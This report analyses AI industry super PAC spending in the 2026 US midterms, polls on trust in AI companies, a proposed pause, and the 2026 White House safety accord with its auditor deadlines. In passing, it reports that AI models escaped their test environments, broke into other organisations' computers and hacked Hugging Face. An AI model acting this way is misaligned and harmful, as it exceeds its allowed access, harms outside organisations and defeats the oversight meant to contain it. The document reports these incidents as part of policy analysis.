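Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with plans to spend $100 million, according to Fortune (2025). The largest individual donors besides the Brockmans are Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who gave $25 million each. The network wants a single set of national AI rules that overrides state laws. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) traced $20 million from the network to Think Big, a super PAC aimed at Democratic voters, and another $20 million to American Mission, which is aimed at Republicans.

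Public First, a network that wants stronger safeguards, started a few months later to oppose it. Its best-known backer is Anthropic, which has given the network's non-profit, Public First Action, $40 million in total, including $20 million in February 2026. According to WYSU (2026), Anthropic said it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines" while others made AI policy. The non-profit funds two super PACs, Jobs and Democracy, which supports Democrats, and Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans.

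Anthropic barred anyone from using its February gift to influence federal elections, so it can claim, much as OpenAI does, that it hasn't paid for campaign advertising. But Public First Action had passed about $24 million to its super PACs by November, and the law requires it to spend more than that on other work. Anthropic's money can pay for that work, which leaves the non-profit free to spend more of its unrestricted donations on elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave the network $1 million himself, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

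If Anthropic's condition covers both gifts and Public First Action has respected it, all $24 million came from donors the public can't identify. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* criticised this arrangement when the sum was $5.5 million, and noted that the non-profit lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue.

Leading the Future's super PACs name their donors but are less open about whom they pay. In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, complained to the FEC that they were hiding their real suppliers. According to the group's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending*, 97% of Think Big's disbursements had gone to one new company, and 94% of American Mission's had gone to another. Both companies were formed on the same day. They registered in Delaware and gave mail centres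 as their addresses, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026).

By late October the network had sent more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, according to an analysis by The Intercept summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). The Campaign Legal Center argues that the law requires super PACs to name the firms that do the work, and suspects that those firms wanted to avoid bad publicity. These remain allegations, and a ruling could take years because the FEC needs four commissioners to open an investigation. NOTUS reported in May that it had been short of that number for more than a year.

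Meta, by contrast, gives corporate money and concentrates on state races. The Brennan Center reported that Meta had pledged tens of millions of dollars to each of two groups, one for California and one for state candidates elsewhere. In Texas, a Meta-backed committee spent over $1.2 million on state primaries, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Totals for congressional races exclude this money, although state legislatures have passed most of the binding rules on AI safety.

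### How much they spent

AI super PACs spent about $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to Molly White's tracker, Tech Influence Watch, as cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). A figure of $250 million also circulated after the election, but it includes spending by the cryptocurrency industry. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) attributes $170 million of it to crypto, which leaves about $80 million for AI.

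A second tracker, run by the publication Transformer, had counted $72.3 million by 6 November. The gap is unsurprising because the trackers can differ over which committees count as AI groups, and the super PACs' final reports were not due until December. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) splits Transformer's total into $27.9 million from the industry side and $44.4 million from groups that want stricter rules. Those groups include Public First and committees with money from teachers' unions and Democratic donors.

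So the side asking for more regulation spent more on these races, which is hard to reconcile with the common view that the industry is buying its way out of rules. But Leading the Future had also raised a lot of money that it chose not to spend. *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (Campaign Legal Center, 2026) gives a higher total still, over $180 million, because it counts what AI companies, executives and investors gave to super PACs and secretive non-profits, including money that had not been spent on a race.

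### The Bores primary

The most expensive fight was over a House seat in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman and former Palantir engineer, had written the RAISE Act, New York's law on safety frameworks and incident reports. He was running in the Democratic primary for the 12th District and wanted to write federal AI rules too. Leading the Future made him its first target. By 19 February it had spent $1.1 million against him, and Public First's Democratic arm then spent $450,000 supporting him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026).

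Published totals for spending on the race range from $21 million to $29 million. Nearly all sources agree that Leading the Future spent about $8 million, but they differ on which groups to count on the other side. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* counts only Public First's network. AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*, a summary of The Verge's reporting from FEC data, includes other committees that supported Bores.

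| Count | For Bores | Against Bores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First's network alone (NOTUS) | About $13 million | Not counted | Not given |
| The two main networks (Sledge) | About $13 million, by subtraction | About $8 million | $21.3 million |
| All the pro-Bores AI committees and Leading the Future (AInauten) | $19.26 million | $8.15 million | $27.41 million |
| AI and technology groups in general (WYSU) | Not split | Not split | Over $29 million |

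About $6 million of the support for Bores therefore came from outside Public First's network. Stan's figure of about $15 million for Public First doesn't quite match these figures and may include spending by some of these allies. The best estimate for comparing the two sides is $19 million against $8 million.

Bores lost on 23 June with 35% of the vote to Micah Lasher, another member of the Assembly, who won 39.1%. Lasher was the favourite, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg had put $10 million behind him, as Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*. In his victory speech, Lasher told the two AI companies "I won’t be taking my cues from either of you" and pledged to pursue the same AI regulation as Bores. Leading the Future had helped to defeat Bores, but the winner supported his policy. Public First and its allies had spent more than twice as much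 as Leading the Future on the losing side.

Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive, told Rogelberg that this kind of spending is partly a signal to other politicians, so keeping Bores out of Congress may not have been the main aim. The signal is that politicians who write AI rules without consulting the industry can expect to be attacked, and that those who write AI rules can expect help from Public First's side. In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), White made a similar point about messages to other candidates.

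It is hard to say which message other politicians received. Bot Mutiny, citing The Intercept, reports that Bores thinks the money drew more attention to AI as a political issue, though a losing candidate has some reason to think so. The same week, Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whom the White House had pressed to drop his AI transparency bill, won his state Senate race after months of attacking AI money. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that he plans to continue. Politicians who decided to leave AI alone would not have announced it, so the visible cases probably understate the threat.

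### Safe seats and a Democratic wave

The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, more than they went on to spend in the general election. Leading the Future still had a large reserve in July, and Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) suggested that the biggest spending might lie ahead. Sledge found that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent.

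Sledge attributes this to the super PACs noticing how unpopular AI had become. That is plausible, but super PACs also have ordinary reasons to spend in safe seats. White describes a strategy of giving small sums to near-certain winners, which rewards loyal politicians and improves a super PAC's win rate. Fairshake, the crypto super PAC on which the AI groups modelled themselves, backed the winner in all 74 races where its candidate was a favourite but in only 10 of 18 competitive ones. An AI super PAC's overall win rate is therefore very weak evidence of its power.

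Leading the Future did badly in races where the outcome was in doubt. It spent the most on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, who lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Stan puts the network's spending on Graham at $4.8 million. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, puts it at nearly $4.1 million, and Gage puts it at $3.2 million, based on the filings then available. Republicans whom the network had supported also lost close House races in Montana and North Carolina.

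The election results can't show that voters punished candidates for taking AI money, because Democrats won both houses of Congress and flipped more than 40 House seats. They even won the South Carolina seat, which had been Republican since 1964 (Vanden Heuvel, 2026, *Final Thoughts on Progressives’ Biggest Night in a Generation*). A Republican who received AI money was likely to do badly whatever voters thought of the donors.

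Public First's results give a rough way to separate the effect of party from that of AI policy, since it backed candidates from both parties with money from the same donors. Its Democrats won, including Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047, while its Republicans mostly lost. In Florida's 25th District, where Public First and Leading the Future were on opposite sides, the Democrat supported by Leading the Future won. Party explains these results much better than AI policy does. Party may also explain the results of the Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, another group hostile to the industry. All ten candidates they opposed in the general election lost, but nine were Republicans.

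Many voters also couldn't easily tell that AI donors were involved. Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns from the two networks and found that the advertisements often didn't mention AI. Think Big praised a Democrat in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA", while American Mission called a Republican in Texas a "MAGA warrior". Public First's super PACs ran similar advertisements. A politician who won with such help has no mandate from voters on AI, but may well feel indebted to the donors.

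Data centres were a more visible issue. Voters sided against them in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that anger about them helped Democrats in key races. But people can object to a noisy data centre or a higher electricity bill without knowing or caring who paid for a candidate's advertisements.

In October, before any of these results, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The Bores race and the networks' later caution are consistent with his remark. He was judging whether the tactic succeeds, so we can't tell from this whether he objected to the aim. Leading the Future says it is preparing for 2028.

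### What the donors wanted

Spending is better evidence of what donors want than of what voters think. Leading the Future's donors paid for $8 million of attacks on the author of a law that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. Andreessen Horowitz, an investor, had never promised to publish one, so its founders broke no promise by opposing him. OpenAI had made that promise in Seoul, so if its president was content to fund a campaign against the author of a similar law, there is reason to doubt how much the company's leaders wanted the promise to bind them.

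The doubt should be moderate. Brockman gave his $25 million in 2025, before OpenAI began to support mandatory federal rules, and he said in May 2026 that he didn't agree with all of Leading the Future's spending decisions. The super PAC itself endorsed the RAISE Act after spending millions against Bores. But the act was already law by then, so the group gave up almost nothing by endorsing it, and the endorsement deserves much less weight than the attacks.

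Anthropic's $40 million, by contrast, suggests that it intends to keep its safety promises, since a company that expected to break them would have little reason to spend money supporting laws that would punish it for doing so. But the spending could also be self-interested. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* mentions the cynical view that the companies are fighting over which of them will influence future law. Strict rules could also burden rivals more than Anthropic, which already does much of what such rules would require. And $40 million is a small sum for a company that the Campaign Legal Center values at close to $1 trillion.

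The gift is still decent evidence that Anthropic wants binding rules, because it made enemies in the White House and among investors when it could have stayed quiet. But it is poor evidence that the company will keep its voluntary promises. Anthropic made its first donation in February 2026, the same month it withdrew its general promise to pause. The two decisions are consistent. If a company believes it would lose too much by being careful alone, it has a good reason to want a law that makes its rivals careful too. Until such a law exists, the same belief makes its unilateral promises less reliable.

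## How far the public and decision-makers believe AI companies

Most Americans don't trust the people who run AI companies. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of adults released on 30 September, found that 74% had little or no trust in them, including 45% who had none. Another 21% had some trust, and 3% had a lot.

Other polls that autumn gave similar results. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% of adults said they were worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm (International Business Times, *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI*, 2026). In a Time opinion piece, *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms*, Johnson (2026) writes that most voters don't trust the companies' leaders to act in society's best interests.

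These questions are about motives and effort, which isn't quite the same as whether a company will keep its promises. Someone could distrust Sam Altman and still expect OpenAI to publish a report with its next model, because people would notice if it didn't. It's also possible to admire Dario Amodei but doubt that Anthropic would ever pause.

Low trust also doesn't show that the companies have broken their word, since most respondents probably know little about what the companies promised. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September poll of 1,502 registered voters in which AI came last of 13 issues they cared about. Respondents who have never heard of the Seoul commitments can't be judging whether Mistral kept them. Answers about trust are more likely to reflect recent news, such as OpenAI's models hacking Hugging Face, or a general dislike of tech billionaires.

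Trust can still affect credibility, because a company that fears for its reputation has a reason to keep its promises, but it can't lose the trust of the 45% who already have none. Distrust also doesn't seem to have driven many customers away. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026) found that regular use of AI tools had risen even though voters had become much warier of the industry. Public opinion therefore probably puts less pressure on AI companies to keep their promises than Klein and Leffler's model suggests. The opinions of business customers, investors and staff may matter more, but surveys of the general public don't measure them.

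### Distrust of the companies and worry about AI

It is easy to confuse distrust of AI companies with worry about the technology. The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC asked adults about the pace of AI development in late September. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% chose "too fast", including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Three other polls asked about pace in the same month:

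| Poll, September 2026 | Who answered | What they were choosing between | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults, margin of error 2.9 points | AI is developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Adults | Slowing AI development would be good or bad | 55% good, 13% bad |
| Quinnipiac | Adults | Four options for what AI companies should do | 30% stop until someone can evaluate safety, 47% slow down |
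| Poll for Alex Bores's organisation | 1,502 registered voters | Whether AI is moving too fast | Half said it is |

The share of people who seem to want slower AI development ranges from about half to 77%. Opinion can't have changed that much within a month, so differences in wording and respondents probably explain most of the gap. Quinnipiac's option to stop included a reason, that companies should first establish whether their systems are safe, and people may agree more readily with a proposal that comes with a justification.

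A new organisation launched by Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, commissioned the poll that Gold describes. The poll also found that voters of both parties want the American public, not billionaires in Silicon Valley, to decide AI's future.

These answers about pace do not measure trust in the companies. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) point out in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that leaders of frontier AI companies were also calling for a slowdown, so a respondent who answered "too fast" may have been agreeing with a company leader such as Amodei.

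### Who should make the rules

Questions about who should regulate AI are more relevant to voluntary promises. In December 2025, Fox News asked voters who should oversee the technology. The tech industry came first with 28%, ahead of state governments with 26%, Congress with 24% and the president with 11%. But 61% of voters chose some part of government, so government might well have come first if the poll had offered it as a single answer.

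The industry also does fairly well when compared with politicians. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports a June poll that asked whose judgement on AI regulation people would trust more, an AI company's chief executive or their own member of Congress. The member of Congress led by 34% to 26%, and 40% weren't sure. Among people who use AI every day, the chief executive led by 44% to 34%. Daily users know the products better than most people, but using a chatbot reveals very little about how carefully its developer tests for dangerous abilities.

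Independent bodies seem to be more popular than either government or the AI industry. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the group people trusted most to regulate AI was independent experts outside government and the industry. In an earlier survey, the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked who should determine how advanced AI develops. Technology companies came fourth, behind international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations.

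Navigator is a progressive polling project, and the Future of Life Institute campaigns for strict rules on AI, so both had some interest in this result. But Quinnipiac University's pollsters got an even clearer result when they asked about requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", with 86% in favour and 9% against. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports that 74% of voters in a Harvard CAPS/Harris survey wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI.

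The Quinnipiac question bears most directly on voluntary promises because it asks about requiring companies to meet standards. Only 14% of respondents didn't support the requirement, while 24% had at least some trust in the companies' leaders, so at least two-fifths of those who trusted the leaders must have supported it. You can believe that a company means what it promises and still want a law in case its managers change or its rivals catch up.

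President Trump urged AI companies to "self-police" and did not propose new federal laws, according to International Business Times UK's *74% of Americans Don't Trust AI Leaders* (2026). EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that he had written in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a "strong and smart" president. In a November Reuters/Ipsos poll described in the same article, 26% of registered voters approved of his handling of AI and 56% disapproved.

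The public doesn't have much confidence in Congress either. According to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026), most voters told Reuters/Ipsos in October that Congress and the administration were taking AI's risks too lightly and that the government should write new rules. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to do a good job on AI. Much of the public therefore wants politicians to write binding rules but doesn't trust them to do so, which may explain why independent experts are popular.

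### Changes over time, between parties and in Britain

Distrust has probably grown, though the best evidence for this concerns businesses in general. Quinnipiac asked adults the same two questions in April 2025 and March 2026. The share who thought businesses weren't transparent enough about their use of AI rose from 73% to 76%, and the share who thought the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% to 74% (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). The three-point rise could easily be sampling error, and the transparency question covers a bank that uses a chatbot as much as the company that built it.

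Gallup's 2026 survey with Bentley University found that Americans' attitudes towards AI had worsened after improving for two years. Young adults in particular had become more sceptical of how businesses use it. The longest trend comes from Fox News, which asked voters in 2019 and June 2026 whether Big Tech or big government was the greater threat to the country's future. The share choosing Big Tech rose from 35% to 52%, while the share choosing big government fell from 58% to 47%. Some of that change must reflect opinions about social media and the government of the day.

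The clearest sign that trust differs from credibility comes from the Axios Harris Poll 100, an annual ranking of companies' reputations. OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, but 12 points higher in 2026 (Axios, 2026). Both groups were judging the same record of kept and broken promises, and the gap widened after the presidency changed parties, so it seems to have more to do with party loyalty than with anything OpenAI did about its commitments.

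In Britain, YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found that most people have a negative opinion of AI firms, though tobacco and gambling companies are far more unpopular. YouGov asked for a general opinion and Quinnipiac asked about trust in leaders, so we can't use the two results to judge whether Britons or Americans are more suspicious. A figure like 74% is harder to interpret without a similar comparison between industries, since we don't know how many Americans would say they trust the leaders of oil companies or banks.

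### What voters think of AI money

AI donors' spending in the midterms gave voters another reason for suspicion. Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026) reports an October poll in which voters considered AI money more toxic than money from AIPAC, a pro-Israel lobby group whose election spending has been especially controversial among Democrats.

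That comparison ranks two controversial donors but doesn't by itself show how many votes a candidate loses by accepting help from either. People who answer a poll question about AI money also learn from it where the money came from, which many of the advertisements didn't mention.

The suspicion extends beyond elections. In January 2026 the Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, surveyed about 1,800 people. It found that 61% thought such companies had too much influence in Washington, while 19% said they did not. It also found that 54% thought the Trump administration was too close to Big Tech and often put the companies' interests first.

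People who think this way may be equally suspicious of Anthropic's gift to a group that wants strict rules and the Brockmans' gift to one that wants light rules. The two gifts are very different as evidence about the companies' promises, but a general question about AI money can't capture that difference. Voters who hear only that "AI companies" are buying influence have little reason to look for it.

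### Experiments on hypocrisy

Polls can't show whether lobbying makes people stop believing a company's promises, because people who already dislike a company may pay more attention to its lobbying. An experiment could separate these two explanations, and researchers have run such experiments on hypocrisy outside AI.

In *Corporate Hypocrisy* (2009), the marketing scholars Tillmann Wagner, Richard Lutz and Barton Weitz showed people a company's statement about its social responsibility and a report that it had behaved differently. People judged the company more hypocritical when the statement came before the report than when it came after. The contradiction did damage in either order, so a company could end up worse off than if it had made no statement. More abstract wording could reduce the damage. If people react to AI companies in the same way, a company protects its reputation by making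 vague promises, which outsiders can't check.

Admitting the contradiction may also help. In *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (2017), Jillian Jordan and colleagues found that people judged hypocrites more harshly than those who lied outright about their own good behaviour. But people did not think badly of those who condemned something and admitted doing it themselves. The study covered judgements of individuals, and people may be less forgiving of companies. If the result also applies to companies, Anthropic should have lost less trust by publicly explaining why it withdrew its promise to pause than it would have by withdrawing it quietly.

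An AI version of these experiments could show one group a company's promise to test its models. A second group would see the promise along with news that the company had lobbied against a law requiring the tests, and a third would see the promise and an outside auditor's report. Any difference in trust from the first group would be the effect of the lobbying news or the audit. A fourth group could see the promise and an audit that confirms only that the company has a testing policy. If people trusted that audit as much as a thorough one, companies would have little reason to pay for the thorough one.

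### When four companies endorsed a pause

Officials, investors and rival firms know far more about AI companies than most survey respondents do, but they have their own interests. Their reactions to a proposed pause in September 2026 show both their knowledge and their interests.

On Saturday 12 September, Amodei published an essay proposing new rules for AI. That weekend Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which owns xAI, endorsed a potential pause in AI development after a series of hacking incidents and impressive demonstrations by new models. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026, Axios) reports that critics quickly attacked the idea, often by questioning the companies' motives.

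Gavin Baker, a prominent technology investor, accepted that Amodei was sincere but said the proposals "would be good for his business over the long-term". The White House adviser David Sacks and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley had repeatedly argued that a slowdown arranged by the leading companies could preserve their lead. The timing was also awkward, because Anthropic's leaders were warning that the technology might destroy humanity while the company was expected to file within days to sell shares to the public, a sale that could raise $100 billion and value it at $2 trillion.

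The critics have a good point about incentives. A leading company loses much less by pausing with its rivals than by pausing alone, because they can't overtake it in the meantime. An insincere company might therefore endorse a joint pause as readily as a sincere one, and endorsing a "potential" pause doesn't oblige anyone to stop. OpenAI gave better evidence of sincerity a week later, when it halted its most advanced training.

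A rule can benefit a company and still be a good rule. Baker objected partly because he didn't want "a few humans in control of intelligence". That is a reason to worry about who would run a pause and how it would end, but it doesn't show that the danger is exaggerated. If outsiders could check that all four companies had stopped, the companies' motives would matter much less.

Many of the doubters also had money at stake. Some American businesses use downloadable models because they are cheaper and reduce dependence on the frontier companies, and most of the best downloadable models are Chinese. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Microsoft's Satya Nadella have both embraced downloadable models. Few people expected China to join a voluntary pause, so Olson thought an attempt to control AI could lead to restrictions on Chinese models, and that many American firms might revolt. These firms would have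 had reason to oppose the plan even if they had trusted Anthropic completely. People also disagreed about which outside evaluators were truly independent of the AI companies, which added to the difficulty.

Investors' trades may be better evidence of their beliefs than their public comments are. Global markets dipped on the Monday after the endorsement, which Olson attributes to investors considering what a slowdown would do to the economy. If so, they thought a pause was at least possible, though they may have expected governments to step in rather than companies to stop voluntarily.

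Ortutay and Sanders report that Trump opposed a slowdown because he feared that China would gain an advantage. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, however, 73% of respondents thought developing AI safely and responsibly was more important than keeping the United States ahead, while 23% thought the reverse. An official who opposes binding rules may find a company's promise useful without believing it, so Trump's call for self-policing isn't good evidence that he trusts the companies to police themselves.

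Olson concluded that distrust of AI companies made swift oversight unlikely and that self-regulation was becoming more likely. This is odd, because people who don't believe a company's promises have the most to gain from a law that would make trust unnecessary. Yet in September, distrust of the companies became an argument against the rules the companies were asking for. Two weeks after Olson's article, six companies went to the White House and signed another set of voluntary promises.

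## The 2026 White House accord and the legal force of promises

Six companies signed a one-page promise at the White House on 29 September 2026. Its title is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, but President Trump published it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using his new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects its wording to disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that models had got out of their test environments and, in some cases, into other organisations' computers.

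### What the six companies signed

webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives the fullest account of the text. Each company promises to:

1. monitor its models' abilities and alignment (whether they do what their developers intend) during training and use, in areas such as hacking and biological and chemical threats, and make sure they don't break into computer systems;
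2. empower an internal team to check that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
3. have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work;
4. have an independent committee of its board receive reports from the staff and the auditors, and make sure that someone fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards. They accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and committed to the steps whether or not a law requires them. In this respect the accord is firmer than the 2023 commitments, which the companies intended to keep only until regulations covered the same issues.

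Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but their companies did not sign, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Both companies had signed the earlier White House and Seoul promises.

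Stan also relays reports by Semafor and Politico that Zuckerberg had the idea for the accord and circulated the draft, while Huang and administration officials helped to shape it. A promiser who drafts the text is unlikely to include much that he wasn't already willing to do. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, note that the companies had already taken or promised some of the steps. OpenAI, for example, has had a safety committee of independent directors since 2024.

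Executives signed the accord, and a chief executive can't normally create an independent board committee alone. If the committees meet, that will be some evidence that the boards accept the accord. Almost none of the companies that answered the Business Roundtable study could show such evidence. The committees' independence will vary, though. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg controls most of the votes and could replace a director who displeased him.

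The accord contains no penalty for breaking it. Trump called it "morally binding", but it doesn't bind the companies legally. An American court will normally enforce a promise as a contract only if the other side gave something in return, and the government promised the companies nothing. Trump also compared the document to a constitution and said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*.

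### The deadlines for December and January

The companies agreed on deadlines on 3 December at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines. The last column of the table adds what people outside the companies could check.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do | What outsiders could see |
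|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Little, unless the company describes the team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Whether the company names one |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The announcement |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Little, unless the company publishes them |
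| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance | Whether the company reports a meeting |

The dates make the accord much more precise than it was in September. But a company could meet every deadline before anyone outside it had tested a model, because there is no deadline for an auditor to finish. The board review is only an aim. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the companies "will aim to have" the committee meet, so a company whose committee doesn't meet can say it tried.

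The auditor's task is also narrow. Under the accord, as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. If it designs a filter to stop only the crudest requests for help with a chemical weapon, and the filter stops them, the company passes. The chemical industry's auditors checked management systems in much the same way, with no measurable effect on emissions. The December statement describes the auditor as monitoring "model safety", which could mean something broader, but nobody has published a definition.

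Neither the accord nor the deadlines require a company to publish what the auditor finds. The reports go to the board committee. Yet the stated purpose of the four steps is to give customers and the public confidence in the technology, and a report that only directors see can't do that, whatever it finds. At a minimum, the companies could publish each auditor's name, what it examined, what it wasn't allowed to examine and its main conclusions.

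### A useful start or misplaced faith

In a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) describes the accord as a path towards a self-regulation standard and "in many ways a positive step", but warns that other questions about governing frontier AI remain open. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord balances regulation with the freedom that innovation needs, including innovation in safety.

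The accord has other strengths. It requires an outside assessment, whereas the Seoul commitments asked companies to explain how outsiders took part in judging their risks, "if at all". Nearly all the leading American developers also made the same promise at the same time, so each has less reason to fear that its rivals will save money by skipping the audit. And the government went from a signature to dated tasks in about two months, far faster than most legislation.

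Alex Pascal, the executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, thinks this is the wrong approach altogether. He told reporters that the only way to reduce the harms of AI is through "robust legal liability, regulation and fundamentally changing the race dynamics" that lead developers to make unsafe decisions. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was also sceptical of relying so heavily on self-policing, and pointed to the hacking incidents.

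Pascal's "only" is probably too strong, since the chemical industry's voluntary programme seems to have prevented some accidents. But he is right that the accord doesn't change the race between developers. The companies promise to fix problems, but not to delay a model's release until they have fixed them. A company could receive an alarming audit, start fixing the problems and release the model the same week without breaking its promise. The 2023 promise to test models had the same gap.

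### Who counts as an independent auditor

The accord doesn't define independence. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One auditor might have helped design the controls it later examines. Another might agree to exclude the largest risks, and customers might then mistake a narrow finding for approval of the whole system. Desai wants assessors to disclose their business ties before they start, use defined criteria and submit their work to outside review.

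Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI audits, so stricter qualifications would probably be good for its business. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor, similarly argues that rules would protect careful auditors from cheaper, careless ones. Both auditors have an interest in stricter rules, but the accord does leave room for the kind of audit they warn about.

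Who chooses and pays the auditor probably matters more than the auditor's formal qualifications. The best evidence comes from Gujarat, India, where factories must hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms in India* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment there. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a randomly selected group, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements.

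In an experiment in Gujarat, auditors chosen by the factories they inspected often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was actually above. Auditors who were assigned to factories reported far more truthfully, and those factories then cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't say how much assigning the auditors contributed by itself. Measuring smoke is also much easier than judging an AI model. But the accord has the same arrangement that failed in Gujarat, since each company picks its own auditor and presumably pays it.

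Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed that developers choose among accredited verifiers but also receive audits that the government assigns. The assigned audits would check the chosen verifiers' work, so a verifier that overlooked a serious flaw would risk exposure.

An evaluator can depend on a developer for more than money. METR, a non-profit that tests models for several developers, takes no payment from them for its evaluations, but it has accepted free access to models and free computing power. When it published its evaluation of GPT-5 in August 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required review and approval. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, and OpenAI had a reason to check the text, since it had shared sensitive information. Still, even an unpaid evaluator isn't fully independent if it needs the developer's permission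 to publish and its goodwill to get the next model.

The field is also small, and the people best able to test a frontier model have often worked for a developer or may want to. Desai distinguishes these technical evaluators, who understand how models behave, from assurance professionals, who know how to examine a company's controls and evidence. He argues that neither background qualifies someone to assess everything. Some firms are trying to combine the two. Desai cites a joint scheme from the American accountants' institute and AIUC that pairs a standard audit of a company's controls with technical tests of its AI agents, repeated every quarter.

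A similar argument arose in accounting after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also earned large consulting fees from it. In 2002 Congress barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the public companies they audit, made a committee of independent directors at each company responsible for hiring the auditor, and created a board to inspect auditors' work. The accord includes a similar committee but doesn't make it responsible for hiring the auditor, and it has no equivalent of the ban or the inspections.

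### A standards body for AI

The signatories' regular meetings are the closest thing in the accord to a standards body. However, six competitors who set rules among themselves will tend to choose rules that all six can accept, and if they agree to slow down or delay products together, they may also break antitrust law.

A proposed AI standards body modelled on FINRA, the private regulator of American stockbrokers, could deal with several of these problems if it really worked like FINRA. Every large developer would have to join, including Microsoft and Amazon. The body would charge members fees and employ its own examiners, so no company would pick or directly pay the people who inspected it. It could punish members, and a federal agency would have to approve its rules. Congress could also exempt its work from antitrust law.

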